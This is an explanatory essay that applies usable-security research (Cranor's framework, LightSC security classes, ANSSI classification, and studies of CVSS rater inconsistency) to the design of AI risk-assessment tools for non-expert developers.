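# AI safety assessment tools for non-expert developers: lessons from research on security warnings and security classification

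## Security warnings, security classes and AI safety ratings

An AI safety assessment tool is a questionnaire, decision tree, scoring formula or test suite that rates an AI system, for example with a risk level or a letter grade. Companies and regulators increasingly give these tools to ordinary engineers, who know their own product well but may never have studied how AI systems cause harm. Computer security faced the same problem earlier. Usable security is the study of how people understand and use security mechanisms and how to design those mechanisms for them. For more than two decades, researchers in this field have observed how non-experts (people without specialist training, including many skilled programmers) read, obey and ignore security warnings. More recently, they have observed how developers grade the security of their own products.

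The field dates from the late 1990s, and its best-known early experiment tested encryption software. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave twelve experienced email users 90 minutes with PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email whose graphical interface was good by the standards of the day. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. A third of them signed and encrypted the message correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that the program had encrypted it. Whitten and Tygar concluded that security needs its own usability standard. They defined security software as usable if its intended users reliably learn which security tasks they have to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with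 the interface to keep using it. They also described the "unmotivated user", who sits down to send email and for whom security is at best a secondary goal.

### Warning a person and asking a person to rate

When a browser detects a problem with a connection, it displays a warning, and the user decides whether to leave or continue. Researchers can measure whether users understand the danger and whether they take the safe course, with or without understanding it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) call these comprehension and adherence in *Improving SSL Warnings*.

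A person using an assessment tool first supplies the judgements and then reads the result. One such result is a security class, a letter from A (best) to F (worst) computed from a system's exposure to attack and the harm a breach would do. In the tool for software teams that Shrestha, Johansen and Johansen (2024) describe in *LightSC*, the letter depends on what a team member enters about the system.

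Browser warnings and security classes can be wrong for different reasons. When a browser warns of a danger that doesn't exist, the fault is in the detection software or a badly configured website, and engineers can look for it there. A security class can be wrong even when its formula is sound, because one person misread one question, and the displayed letter doesn't show that this happened.

PGP 5.0 contained a small assessment tool of this sort. It kept two ratings for every public key: "validity", meaning how sure the user was that the key belonged to the named person, and "trust", meaning how far the user relied on the key's owner to vouch for other keys. Users could set both ratings themselves, but the program also derived a key's validity automatically from the trust ratings of the keys that had signed it. Whitten and Tygar thought this was dangerous because users could give the two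 words their everyday meanings and set the ratings accordingly, without knowing that trust ratings affected validity. In the user test, three participants worried about whether to trust the keys they had downloaded, but none of them used the ratings.

### Three kinds of AI safety assessment tool

Classification questionnaires sort a system into a legal or organisational category. For example, the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* helps users find out which rules of the EU's AI Act may apply to their system. The Commission's AI Office launched it in October 2025, according to RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, and still labels it a beta version. The Czech telecoms regulator (CTU) cautions in *Calculator* that the checker's output is neither legal advice nor the Commission's official position.

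Such a questionnaire leaves difficult legal judgements to its user. Lawyers who tested the checker for ZwillGen's *The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) found that users have to identify their own role, for instance as provider (roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) or deployer (whoever uses it professionally). They also have to decide whether they are dealing with a general-purpose AI model or a system. In the firm's experience, clients need the most help with these questions. A user unsure whether the Act covers a product at all gets five boxes containing the Act's definition of an AI system, and apparently has to tick all five for the product to count as one. The tester ticked three. A cautious engineer and a less cautious one could tick different boxes for the same product, and the checker could not detect the difference.

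Harm-finding aids help a team think of what might go wrong. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds an alert symbol to a tool for writing prompts, and the symbol opens a panel of relevant news stories and AI-generated examples of harm. With the newer *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the user describes a product and a language model sorts the description into eight features, such as technology type and application domain. A ranking formula then picks the five most relevant cases from 2,034 past AI incidents. For a digital wallet, it picked a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. RiskLens also displays initial ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

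Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens with 21 people, who drew up a risk assessment plan, explored the incidents and then revised the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 survey dimensions. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from spending longer on the problem. It used surveys, diagrams, recordings and interviews, but did not check whether participants' likelihood or harm scores were right by comparing them with reference ratings, which usually come from an expert panel.

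Automated test reports take most of the judging away from the engineer. MLCommons, an industry association that publishes AI benchmarks, runs one called AILuminate. Its official safety test sends a chat system 12,000 private prompts per language across twelve categories of hazard, and a group of specialised AI models decides which of the responses break the rules. The report then gives one of five grades. Four of them depend on a comparison with a reference system:

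| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses |

A safety grade can be hard to interpret. If the reference system breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, a system that breaks them on 2.8%, or 336 of 12,000, still earns "Good". According to the guidance in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, written for version 0.5, good grades indicate risk as low as or lower than the reference's within the tested scope, not that a system is risk free. The current scale allows slightly more risk than that. The test also covers only single exchanges, so it misses hazards that need a longer conversation to appear. Stanford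 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but that safety fell in every model tested when testers used prompts designed to get round its safeguards. An engineer who sees only the grade will know none of this. MLCommons (2026) plans to condense the results further, into a risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists.

### One engineer, one form, and Cranor's framework

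*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) is the most useful guide to where a person can go wrong with an AI safety assessment tool. Cranor starts from a model in the science of warnings, in which someone sends a communication, a receiver processes it in stages, and some behaviour follows or fails to follow. She extends the model beyond warnings to notices, status indicators, training and policies.

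Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells software for sorting job applications. Company policy requires her to complete an AI risk form before every release. She answers questions about the people affected, the likelihood of harm and the safeguards in place, and a formula turns her answers into a rating of "low", "medium" or "high". In Cranor's terms, the form is a policy, while the rating is closer to a notice, which describes something and leaves the reader to judge what to do about it. The engineer can fail to respond properly to either communication.

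The first step is delivery, in which the engineer has to notice the communication and pay attention for long enough to take it in. This fails more often than designers expect. Cranor cites a study in which a quarter of the participants said they had not noticed warning symbols in a browser toolbar, even after being explicitly told to look. A compulsory form is harder to miss, but the engineer may not realise that it applies to her. If her team has only adjusted how the software weighs work experience, she may not be sure whether that counts as releasing an AI system. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper about developers who stay away from responsible AI (RAI) work, expresses this attitude in its title. Attention also declines with repetition, which researchers call habituation. By the tenth release, she may well be pasting in her answers from the ninth.

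Developers also have to understand the form, and misunderstanding it can do more harm than misunderstanding a warning. In one of Cranor's case studies, some users mistook a warning about a fraudulent website for a temporary fault and kept clicking the link in the email to try again. They stayed safe because the browser went on blocking the page. A risk form has no such safeguard. If the engineer takes "people affected" to mean her paying customers, the recruiters, and forgets the job applicants, the form will accept her answer and probably return a lower rating. Cranor also separates understanding a message from knowing what to do about it. The engineer may understand that "high" is bad but not know how to lower the rating.

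Cranor's framework also includes an application stage, in which people remember what they have learned and recognise the situations it fits. In the case study of fraudulent websites she marks this stage "not applicable", because the browser decides when the warning is relevant. Filling in a risk form, however, consists mostly of application. The engineer has to apply a general phrase such as "vulnerable groups" to her own software and recognise, for example, that an applicant with a long employment gap due to illness might belong to one.

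Intention also matters, and for Cranor it covers both beliefs and motivation. A user who went past a browser's warning explained that since the browser offered a way to proceed, "I figured it couldn't be that bad". A risk form that returns "high" and then lets the release go ahead could easily leave the same impression. Motivation is a problem too, because the engineer's main task is to ship the software and a high rating means delay. Studies of assessment tools may understate this problem. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for such studies, and that earlier studies did not control for motivation.

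An engineer who is willing and understands every word may still lack the capability to do what an assessment tool asks. Cranor added this component because some security failures happen when a system asks people to do things they cannot do, such as a password policy that requires staff to memorise many random-looking strings. The likelihood question on a risk form may be similarly beyond an engineer's capability, because before release there is no record of failures in use. An expert might not be able to give a sound number either. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023), in *Eight Lightweight Usable Security Principles for Developers*, suggest as a rule of thumb that if the designer cannot write down rules that would settle a decision automatically, the decision is probably too hard for many users.

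The remaining source of error is the engineer's behaviour. She can follow a bad plan, forget a step or click the wrong option. She can also do everything as intended but be unable to check the outcome, a problem that Cranor, borrowing from the designer Don Norman, calls the gulf of evaluation. Users of Windows XP, for example, had trouble working out who could open a file after they changed its permissions. The outcome of a risk form is even harder to check, because a system wrongly rated "low" may run for months before it harms anyone, if it ever does.

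Cranor advises designers to look for tasks they can take away from the person before trying to fix any of these failures. Early anti-virus programs prompted users to decide what to do with every infected file, and later ones quarantined the files automatically. AILuminate removes much of the person's work, and RiskLens removes some of it by extracting a product's features from a description. Automation is limited when a task requires knowledge of context, which is one of Cranor's main reasons for keeping a human in the loop. The engineer is given a form because she knows who the customers are and how they actually use the software.

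Cranor presented the framework as a checklist and deliberately left the relations between its parts vague. She wrote that its usefulness to security engineers still needed testing. The framework gives no failure rates. Applying it to AI risk forms is an extrapolation, though its stages seem general enough for that use.

### End users, developers and experts

Evidence about one group may not hold for another, and three groups matter here. End users are people who see a browser warning while doing something else. They decide for themselves, and the data at risk is often their own.

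Experts, who have training in security or AI safety, follow complicated instructions more easily, but Cranor notes that they may also second-guess a warning and underestimate the danger. Their training therefore does not guarantee that they will follow the warning.

Developers without safety training are the people most likely to be given an AI risk form. Gorski and colleagues consider software developers key to usable security because developers decide which protections reach everyone else, usually in products whose main selling point isn't security. Technical skill doesn't make developers security experts. Whitten and Tygar's twelve participants included programmers, but before the test none of the twelve could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography. The 21 people who tried RiskLens all had recent hands-on experience with AI, but they were graduate students and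 researchers with no release date to meet, so they may not represent working developers. Shrestha and colleagues define their target group more broadly. It includes developers and system designers who may have some basic security training, as well as chief executives and managers who know what a product is for and what a failure would cost, but not necessarily how it works.

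## Turning an expert security classification into a tool for developers

Security researchers devised the method behind LightSC, but the first developers and students who tried to apply it couldn't. Over about nine months, Shrestha and colleagues turned it into a web tool that people could use without an expert's help. They designed it for DevSecOps teams, which release small software updates often and check security throughout development instead of hiring outsiders to attack the finished product. Security classification usually suits these teams badly because it requires specialists, long documents and more time than they have between releases.

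Shrestha and colleagues propose five principles for a classification method that would suit them:

1. It is dynamic, so a team can redo the classification quickly and cheaply after every update.
2. It comes as a tool, with one interface for people and another through which the team's other programs can run it.
3. People who are not security experts find it easy to use.
4. Someone, perhaps a security expert, judges the impact of a breach by hand, once, at the start.
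5. It concentrates on the protections a team can build into its system, and less on who might attack.

The researchers drew the principles from their own experience and concede that they are debatable. The method they chose already treated impact and protections according to these principles. They left quick re-classification to the companies that adopt the tool, so the project focused on building the tool and making it easy to use.

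### How the calculation works

The method descends from a French scheme for the computers that run factories, railways and waterworks. In ANSSI's *Cybersecurity for Industrial Control Systems* (2014), the work of the French national cybersecurity agency, a system's exposure depends on its complexity and on its connections to the outside world. The person doing the rating then turns exposure into likelihood with a formula:

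L = E + ⌈(A + U − 2) / 2⌉

L is the likelihood of an attack, and E is the exposure, from 1 to 5. A is the strength of the expected attacker, from 1 for an untargeted virus to 5 for a state. U rises from 1 to 4 as control over the system's users loosens. The brackets mean rounding up. One of ANSSI's worked examples is the remotely managed water supply of an area with 500,000 inhabitants. Its sites communicate over public telephone lines, so E is 5. A and U are both 3, so L is 7. Another table combines this likelihood with an impact of 3 ("moderate") to put the system in class 2. Class 3 has the heaviest obligations.

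The formula affects the class less than it appears to. ANSSI advised against setting A below 3, because industrial systems last so long that a determined attacker will probably want to target them eventually. With A at 3 or more, L always exceeds E by at least one. The class table puts all likelihoods of 4 or more in a single column, so impact alone decides the class of any system with an exposure of 3 or above. This includes every system that uses wireless technology.

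*A Methodology for Security Classification applied to Smart Grid Infrastructures* (Shrestha, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) adapted the scheme to electricity networks. It kept ANSSI's scales for connectivity and impact, but replaced the assessment of the attacker with one of the system's protections. *Criteria for Security Classification of Smart Home Energy Management Systems (long version)* (Shrestha, Johansen and Noll, 2019) defines the levels. Connectivity has five: an isolated system (C1), a wired local network (C2), a wireless network (C3), a private or leased network that may allow remote operation (C4), and a system spread over public infrastructure such as the internet (C5). Protection runs from no security mechanisms (P1) to state-of-the-art mechanisms, advanced monitoring and no known vulnerability (P5). To find the protection level, the user goes through a list of 36 security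 functions, such as end-to-end encryption, automatic updates and tamper resistance.

Connectivity and protection together give the exposure level:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | E4 | E3 | E2 | E1 | E1 |
| C2 | E4 | E4 | E3 | E1 | E1 |
| C3 | E5 | E4 | E3 | E2 | E1 |
| C4 | E5 | E5 | E4 | E2 | E1 |
| C5 | E5 | E5 | E4 | E3 | E2 |

Exposure and impact then give the security class:

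| | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| E2 | A | A | B | B | C |
| E3 | A | B | C | D | E |
| E4 | C | D | E | E | F |
| E5 | C | D | E | F | F |

For example, a system might have connectivity C4, and a breach of it might have a Major impact, which on ANSSI's scale could mean a death. With weak protection (P2), the system's exposure is E5 in the first table and its class is F in the second. If the team raises the protection to P4, exposure falls to E2 and the class improves to B.

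A small misjudgement can change the class by several letters. At P3 the same system has exposure E4 and gets an E, so an engineer who can't decide between P3 and P4 is choosing between an E and a B. Impact matters most in the middle of the table, at E3, where each step in impact moves the class by one letter. At E1 impact makes no difference, so even a system whose breach would be catastrophic gets an A.

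The 2019 report gives an example of a design change that improves the class. An electricity company wants to switch off household appliances when demand peaks. If it sends the commands from a central server, an attacker who takes over the server could turn off many devices at once and unbalance the grid. Shrestha and colleagues rated that impact Major, with C5 and P4, which makes class D. If a hub in each home decides for itself when to switch things off, connectivity drops to C3, impact drops to Minor, and the class becomes A. Part of that improvement comes from the lower impact rating, since the new design would have got a B if impact had stayed at Major. Changing the impact rating does not fit well with the principle that a team can judge impact once and leave it alone.

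### From research papers to a web tool

Shrestha and colleagues first presented the method as they had published it. They presented it to partners in SCOTT, a 57-partner European project on connected devices, and to students in a university course on the security of the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects and machines with network connections. The partners attended a one-hour workshop. The students heard a lecture, took the research papers home, and were told to apply the method to the system in their exercise. People liked the idea of a security class, but nobody understood the method well enough to apply it or suggest concrete improvements. The researchers held another workshop for the partners, using the smart-home system as a worked example and drawing some admittedly superficial parallels to the partners' own products. The partners still couldn't apply the method. One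 said it was unclear where to start, and nearly everyone agreed.

The researchers based their answer on external cognition, a theory by Mike Scaife and Yvonne Rogers about how people use things outside their heads to make thinking easier. For example, a checklist records the order of steps in a task so that people don't have to remember it, and a calculator does the arithmetic for them. LightSC uses both kinds of help, and the checklist came first.

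It had ten steps. The user described the system, its components and what they did (steps 1 to 3), then judged the worst impact of a breach for each component (step 4). In steps 5 to 7 the user identified how the component communicated and over what sort of network, and used this to determine its connectivity level. In step 8 the user compared the component's protections with the list of security functions, and in steps 9 and 10 looked up the exposure and the class.

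Two SCOTT teams tried the steps, one on a skin patch that monitors an elderly person's activity and the other on a system for locating people and equipment inside a refinery. Two to four people attended each workshop, a manager and some developers, and the researchers explained the steps and checked that they understood. During the trials, the researchers twice made major changes to the order and number of the steps, and improved the explanations. By the end, the teams could perform most of the steps with guidance. They also enjoyed changing their designs to see whether the security class improved, and some changes raised the skin patch from class E to class B.

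Participants still found impact and protection level hard to judge. They said that judging impact "looks like the job of a security expert", and none of them was one. Protection level was difficult because it required answers to many specific questions, and team members had to ask colleagues for them. Shrestha and colleagues decided to make the protection list easier to work through. For impact they planned only a better help text, telling users that the level is indicative and needn't be perfect, because they had set out to make the existing method usable, not to improve it. This may have been too relaxed, given how much a one-step difference in impact can change the class.

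The next version was a shared Google spreadsheet with drop-down lists, automatic checks on some entries, and built-in lookup tables. About 15 people joined a webinar, including three organisers. After a half-hour introduction, five teams filled in the spreadsheet for their own products in 7 to 30 minutes. The participants this time included some security experts. All five teams called the method moderately difficult and again named impact and protection level as the hard parts. Everybody still had questions about individual steps or which values to give for impact and connectivity. The students, who had been lost with the research papers, coped much better with the spreadsheet. Participants asked for more automation and for lookup tables they could adapt to other types of system.

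The web tool turned the ten steps into four activities: define a system, add its components, select each component's protections, and press a button to compute the class. Once the user has said whether a component is a device, a hub or a backend system, the tool can mark some protections as not applicable. The researchers demonstrated this version to two teams that already knew the method. Both liked being able to save their work and complained mostly about a lack of help. The final version therefore had explanations next to individual terms and a guide that slides in from the side of any page. It also let users edit the lookup tables, so a team could in principle make the grading of its own product more lenient.

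The researchers also added "beliefs and weights" to the web tool, an idea that didn't come from users. Shrestha, Johansen and Noll's *Building Confidence using Beliefs and Arguments in Security Class Evaluations for IoT* (2020) had extended the method with these numbers, which express how much confidence an assessment deserves. The calculations had been awkward to handle in a spreadsheet, but the web tool could do them.

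Two groups tested the final version. For the first, the researchers organised a contest for small Polish companies with €2,000 in prizes. Representatives of four companies came to the presentation, three teams submitted a report, and one of those teams also answered the survey. The local organiser blamed the low turnout on having to write in English. One team classified a small unmanned boat, which got an F without security measures and a B with them. The second group was four software professionals, three with at least 20 years of experience. All four received a video tutorial and slides, and the researchers also showed two of them the tool in person.

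Software on the website recorded clicks and screen activity for both groups. On the assessment page, the main help menu attracted 0.1% of clicks, while users often clicked the help icons beside individual items. The button that computes the class got 5.6%. Shrestha and colleagues think users were probably changing a few settings and recomputing repeatedly. Developers may have been learning which protections matter, which would be the best use of the tool, but the clicks would look the same if they were searching for answers that produce a better letter.

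Users clicked on the help icon that explains the beliefs and weights, but hardly any changed the default values. In the survey, most respondents picked the beliefs and weights as the hardest part of the tool to understand. Because users kept the defaults, the classes contained almost no information about how sure they were of their answers, which would have been useful to anyone reading the letter afterwards.

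According to the survey, learning the tool took 15 to 60 minutes and applying the method took 30 to 100 minutes. One respondent with a security background learned the tool in three minutes, but he had also had a personal demonstration. These times are for newcomers, and nobody measured how long a team needs to update its class after a new release, which is the figure that matters for the principle of quick re-classification.

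LightSC automated the lookups and addition but left the hard judgements to the user. *SAFER*, a tool that Oser, Feger and colleagues (2020) tested with 20 employees of the physics laboratory CERN, automates much more. It scans the network to identify a device, searches the device's built-in software for components with publicly known vulnerabilities, and works out how quickly the manufacturer tends to repair them. A device with severe vulnerabilities gets a future risk of "critical" if the manufacturer is slow and "medium" if the manufacturer is fast. The employee only reads the result. *SAFER* can do this because many organisations own the same camera or printer, and public databases list the flaws. A team designing a new product has no such records, so a tool for that team has to rely on what its members know.

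### Ease of use and correctness

By the end of the project, Shrestha and colleagues had seen people apply the method to about 17 IoT systems in about 14 workshops and larger events, enough to make their account of what confused people believable. Participants struggled with impact and protection level in the ten-step workshops and again with the spreadsheet, which more teams tried, so these difficulties were probably not specific to one workshop. The researchers do not report difficulty with impact in the final web tool, perhaps because the help had improved or because so few people answered the survey.

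The evidence that the finished tool is easy to use is weaker, since it comes from recordings of a few users and five survey responses. Four respondents found the method moderately easy. The fifth found it easy to understand but hard to apply, because assessing each protection requires deeper knowledge of it. Three of the five had trouble defining the system and its parts, which looks like the simplest activity. Asked who could use the method, three said anyone with a basic understanding of security, one said software developers, and one said only a security expert. The four individual testers weren't typical developers, as they included a chief executive and a chief technology officer with a good background in information security. Most of the individually recruited testers worked for two software companies, and the researchers were already helping one of those companies, eSmart Systems,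 adopt the tool.

LightSC has three authors, two of whom had also helped devise the method, as they disclose in a footnote. People who have invented a method may be slow to conclude that its questions are the problem, though that doesn't make the findings wrong, and the researchers report their early failures candidly. When participants said that impact was a job for an expert, the researchers kept the question and changed the help text.

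The larger gap is that Shrestha and colleagues never compared the class a user computed with the class an expert would give the same system. They also don't report having two users classify the same system separately, so nobody knows how often users would have disagreed. The boat team's B for its secured version may be correct, or the team may have misread some of the questions. The study provides evidence that people without security training can operate LightSC and tolerate it, but it doesn't show that they classify systems accurately.

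Comparing users' classifications with the researchers' own would have taken little effort. The researchers had already published classes for the smart-home system, but used it for demonstrations instead of giving users its description and counting how many assigned the same classes.

The published classes would have made an imperfect answer key, though. Shrestha and colleagues gave the smart-home system protection level P4. Their general description of P4 mentions basic monitoring, which the system had, but their detailed list also includes analysis of the monitored data, and they wrote that the system's gateway did not perform extensive security analysis. A stricter expert could reasonably have chosen P3, which would have changed the centrally controlled design's class from D to E.

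Research on comparable tools doesn't fill the gap. *Tool Support for Risk-driven Planning of Trustworthy Smart IoT* presents a risk assessment tool for developers. Its initial evaluation used one smart-home case and found the approach comprehensible and feasible. For *Tools Supporting Information Security Risk Management in Practice*, Bergström surveyed Swedish government agencies and received 139 answers. The paper notes a lack of studies on how people use such tools at all.

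### Using the recipe for AI safety

Based on their experience, Shrestha and colleagues recommend that anyone turning another expert method into a tool first write it out as a sequence of steps, then test it in a simple computer version such as a shared spreadsheet, and only then build the polished tool. They recommend testing at each stage with both individuals and teams, and with people of varied expertise.

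Writing out the steps would probably help any AI safety method that exists only as a policy document or a research paper. It costs almost nothing, and it addresses the complaint that stopped LightSC's first users. The spreadsheet also helps distinguish problems with the questions from problems with the interface. LightSC's users struggled with impact on paper and again in the spreadsheet, even with drop-down lists and explanations. A question that stays hard in both versions is probably hard in itself. A company that finds such a question in its AI risk form can rewrite it or have someone else answer it before paying for any software.

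The polished tool needs more caution because it is meant to hide most of the process from the user. LightSC's result page still shows the lookup tables and the selections behind the letter. An AI safety tool should do the same so that a colleague can spot a strange answer.

The list of protections would be harder to transfer. A developer can usually establish whether a device encrypts its data or accepts automatic updates. But an AI system can have a content filter that users get round with a cleverly worded prompt, so the list would also have to include test results. Under the 2019 report's rules, a system loses level P5 as soon as somebody discovers a new security issue in it, even if the team hasn't changed anything. This rule would carry over well to AI, where new ways of getting round a model's safeguards could lower its rating.

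Impact is the most serious obstacle. Shrestha and colleagues could treat it as a side issue because a smart meter's planned functions and intended use don't change radically during its life. With AI, the main purpose of the assessment is often to find out how much harm a system could do. The same language model can summarise meeting notes or advise a patient about medication, and a customer can switch from one to the other without the developer changing any code. An expert's judgement from the start of the project wouldn't cover the new use.

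*Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025), from the French agency ANSSI, drops exposure and likelihood from the classification and assigns each system to one of four classes based on the worst harm a cyberattack could cause, before any countermeasures. ANSSI explains that the old method put too many systems in class 3 and had a feedback loop. Adding security measures lowered the estimated likelihood of an attack, which could lower the system's class and therefore the security the scheme required.

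This loop is the purpose of LightSC, because its letter is a grade that good protection is supposed to improve. ANSSI's class, by contrast, states how much protection a system needs. Both are useful, but the designers of an AI safety tool have to decide which kind they are building. If the tool determines how strictly a company must test a product, existing safeguards shouldn't lower the result. LightSC is of little help for that kind of tool, since ANSSI removed the part of the calculation that LightSC automates and kept the question that LightSC's users wanted to hand to an expert.

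ANSSI shows how to make that question easier to answer. Its scales describe each level in concrete terms, such as permanent disability, one death, or a significant impact on 100,000 people, and the new version has an even number of levels so that undecided raters can't choose the middle one. The scales still don't cover harms such as unfair rejections by software that sorts job applications. ANSSI expects each sector to adapt them, but warns that the adapted versions must not significantly lower the levels. It also tells users to add up the damage across all equally vulnerable copies of a networked system, because one attack can hit them all. That seems right for AI as well, since many products may depend on one model, but a developer who sees only her own product can't calculate the total.

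Experts could describe the impact of common uses in advance, and the engineer could pick the use that matches her product. She would no longer have to estimate harm from scratch, but she would still have to notice when a customer who bought the software to sort job applications starts using it to choose which employees to dismiss.

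## Why trained people rate the same case differently

Nobody has counted how often two users of LightSC would give the same system the same letter. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the best-studied rating form in security. CVSS turns a description of a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can exploit) into a score from 0 to 10. Merchants who accept credit cards, for example, have to keep their systems free of flaws that score above 4 (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*). The people who fill in the form are mostly security professionals, but they still disagree with each other, and often with their own earlier answers.

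### Eight questions and one score

FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Most of the research on raters concerns version 3, in which the rater answers eight questions, called base metrics:

| Base metric | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, High |
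| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to take part, for example by opening a file | None, Required |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches components under separate security control | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks | None, Low, High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, Low, High |
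| Availability | How badly the attacker can disrupt the component | None, Low, High |

A formula converts the answers into a severity score, which is rated Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above).

A single answer can change the band. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or any special conditions, and do the greatest possible damage to one component. If nobody else has to take part, FIRST's online calculator gives 9.8, which is Critical. If the rater changes User Interaction from None to Required, the score drops to 8.8, which is High. The formula multiplies four weights for the ease of the attack and adds a term for the damage:

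None: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.85** + 5.87 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.62** + 5.87 = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8

A company that fixes Critical flaws first would fix this one later because one person decided that opening a file counts as user interaction.

### What 196 users disagreed about

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 current CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. The researchers first asked experienced raters which metrics caused arguments, then picked eight security issues to test three of those metrics, Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Each participant rated four issues from short written descriptions. The researchers took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's official examples.

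The participants didn't rate any of the three metrics consistently. The clearest evidence comes from two flaws in the same online course software. In one, the victim has to click on a doctored link, and 76% of raters said that the attack required user interaction. In the other, malicious code stored on the website runs whenever somebody opens the page, and only 58% answered Required. According to FIRST's examples, visiting the page counts as interaction, so the correct answer is Required, but a rater who takes "interaction" to mean falling for a trick could reasonably answer None. The same people rated both flaws, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

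Raters disagreed on Attack Vector for two flaws that involve a malicious PDF file. The official answer is Network when the flaw is in the Chrome browser and Local when it is in Adobe Acrobat, a separate program that opens the file after it arrives. About 70% gave the official answer for Chrome and 60% for Acrobat. Results were worst for Scope, where roughly 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed for each of the five flaws, whichever answer was correct. One participant likened asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing a coin 10 times.

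Two of the eight issues, a missing protective setting on a cookie and a web server that reveals its version number, arguably didn't belong in CVSS. Neither does any damage by itself, and under the CVSS rules a flaw that does no damage scores 0. Only 7% and 9% of raters gave them that score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose scores many companies use as the official ones, had rated both Medium. One participant admitted choosing the Physical attack vector arbitrarily to force a low score. A rater who already has a severity in mind can work backwards to the answers that produce it, and an engineer could do the same with an AI risk form.

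Wunder and colleagues also looked for personal traits that went with correct answers. Years of using CVSS made no detectable difference, and neither did raters' own opinion of how well they knew the documentation. Raters did better if they consulted the documentation while scoring or correctly answered test questions about its definitions. But about 30% had never read the documentation. Most used the online calculator, whose short explanations of each metric may make people feel they know enough.

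Together, the personal factors explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers attributed the inconsistency more to the form, particularly its unclear metrics and scattered documentation, than to raters' experience. They reached this conclusion partly by elimination, and carelessness or an unmeasured trait could explain some of the remaining variation. The two flaws in the course software make the conclusion more convincing.

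### The same person nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rated four issues, two new to them and two they had rated before. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these people changed their severity rating. This must be the share who changed at least one of their two repeat ratings (about 40 people), because only 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) fell in a different severity band, which means about 11 people changed both.

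Of the ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell, so the raters hadn't simply become stricter. Memory probably gave them little help, because in the published *CVSS* follow-up results, only 7 of the 31 people asked about a repeated issue were sure they had seen it before.

The large differences in those results may come from how much damage people expected. The 32 people who re-rated the flaw with malicious code on the website put it in four bands: 1 chose Low, 14 Medium, 11 High and 6 Critical. NVD scored it 5.4, or Medium. User Interaction and Scope can't explain this spread, because with NVD's other answers held fixed, every combination of the two gives a score between 4.6 and 6.4, all of which are Medium. At least 14 of the 17 people who ended up above Medium must have expected more damage than NVD did. Wunder and colleagues had left the damage metrics out of their main analysis because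 the answers depend heavily on context. LightSC's users had the same difficulty with impact.

Raters may also fail to notice which questions divide them. Thirty-nine of the 59 raters agreed that Scope often leads to problems and discussions, but only 16 said this about User Interaction. Yet on one of the new flaws, 18 people answered None for User Interaction and 14 answered Required.

### How much training helps

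Allodi and colleagues recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students, and 19 professionals with a median of six years in security. All attended the same introduction to CVSS and then had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws. The researchers marked the answers against those of FIRST's expert group. They left out the Scope metric because the experts were still debating how to identify its correct value.

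Security knowledge helped. The security students' odds of a mistake on each of the three damage metrics were less than half those of the untrained students. But the professionals were more accurate than the security students only on User Interaction, where their odds of a mistake were about 60% lower. Among the professionals, more years of experience were associated with fewer mistakes on only two of the seven metrics. Most mistakes in all groups were one step away from the expert answer, so few people chose the opposite answer.

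The untrained students said they were confident in about a quarter of their ratings, compared with about half for the other two groups. But this lower confidence isn't a reliable safeguard. One untrained student got all seven metrics wrong for a flaw in the Windows fax software and reported being confident.

An older survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), which Wunder and colleagues summarise, used version 2 of CVSS. Its 384 raters differed from the official severity in 38% of cases. Version 2 had only three severity bands, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, so the raters had fewer ways to differ.

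Organisations that rate flaws professionally disagree as well. Many software companies publish scores for flaws in their own products, and NVD often publishes a second score for the same flaw. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared about 44,000 such pairs and found different scores in 61% of them. They also grouped flaws that a single organisation had described in identical words. Even when the flaws in a group also matched on product and type of weakness, Microsoft had given different answers within 75 of 159 groups. Some of those flaws may have differed in ways the short descriptions left out.

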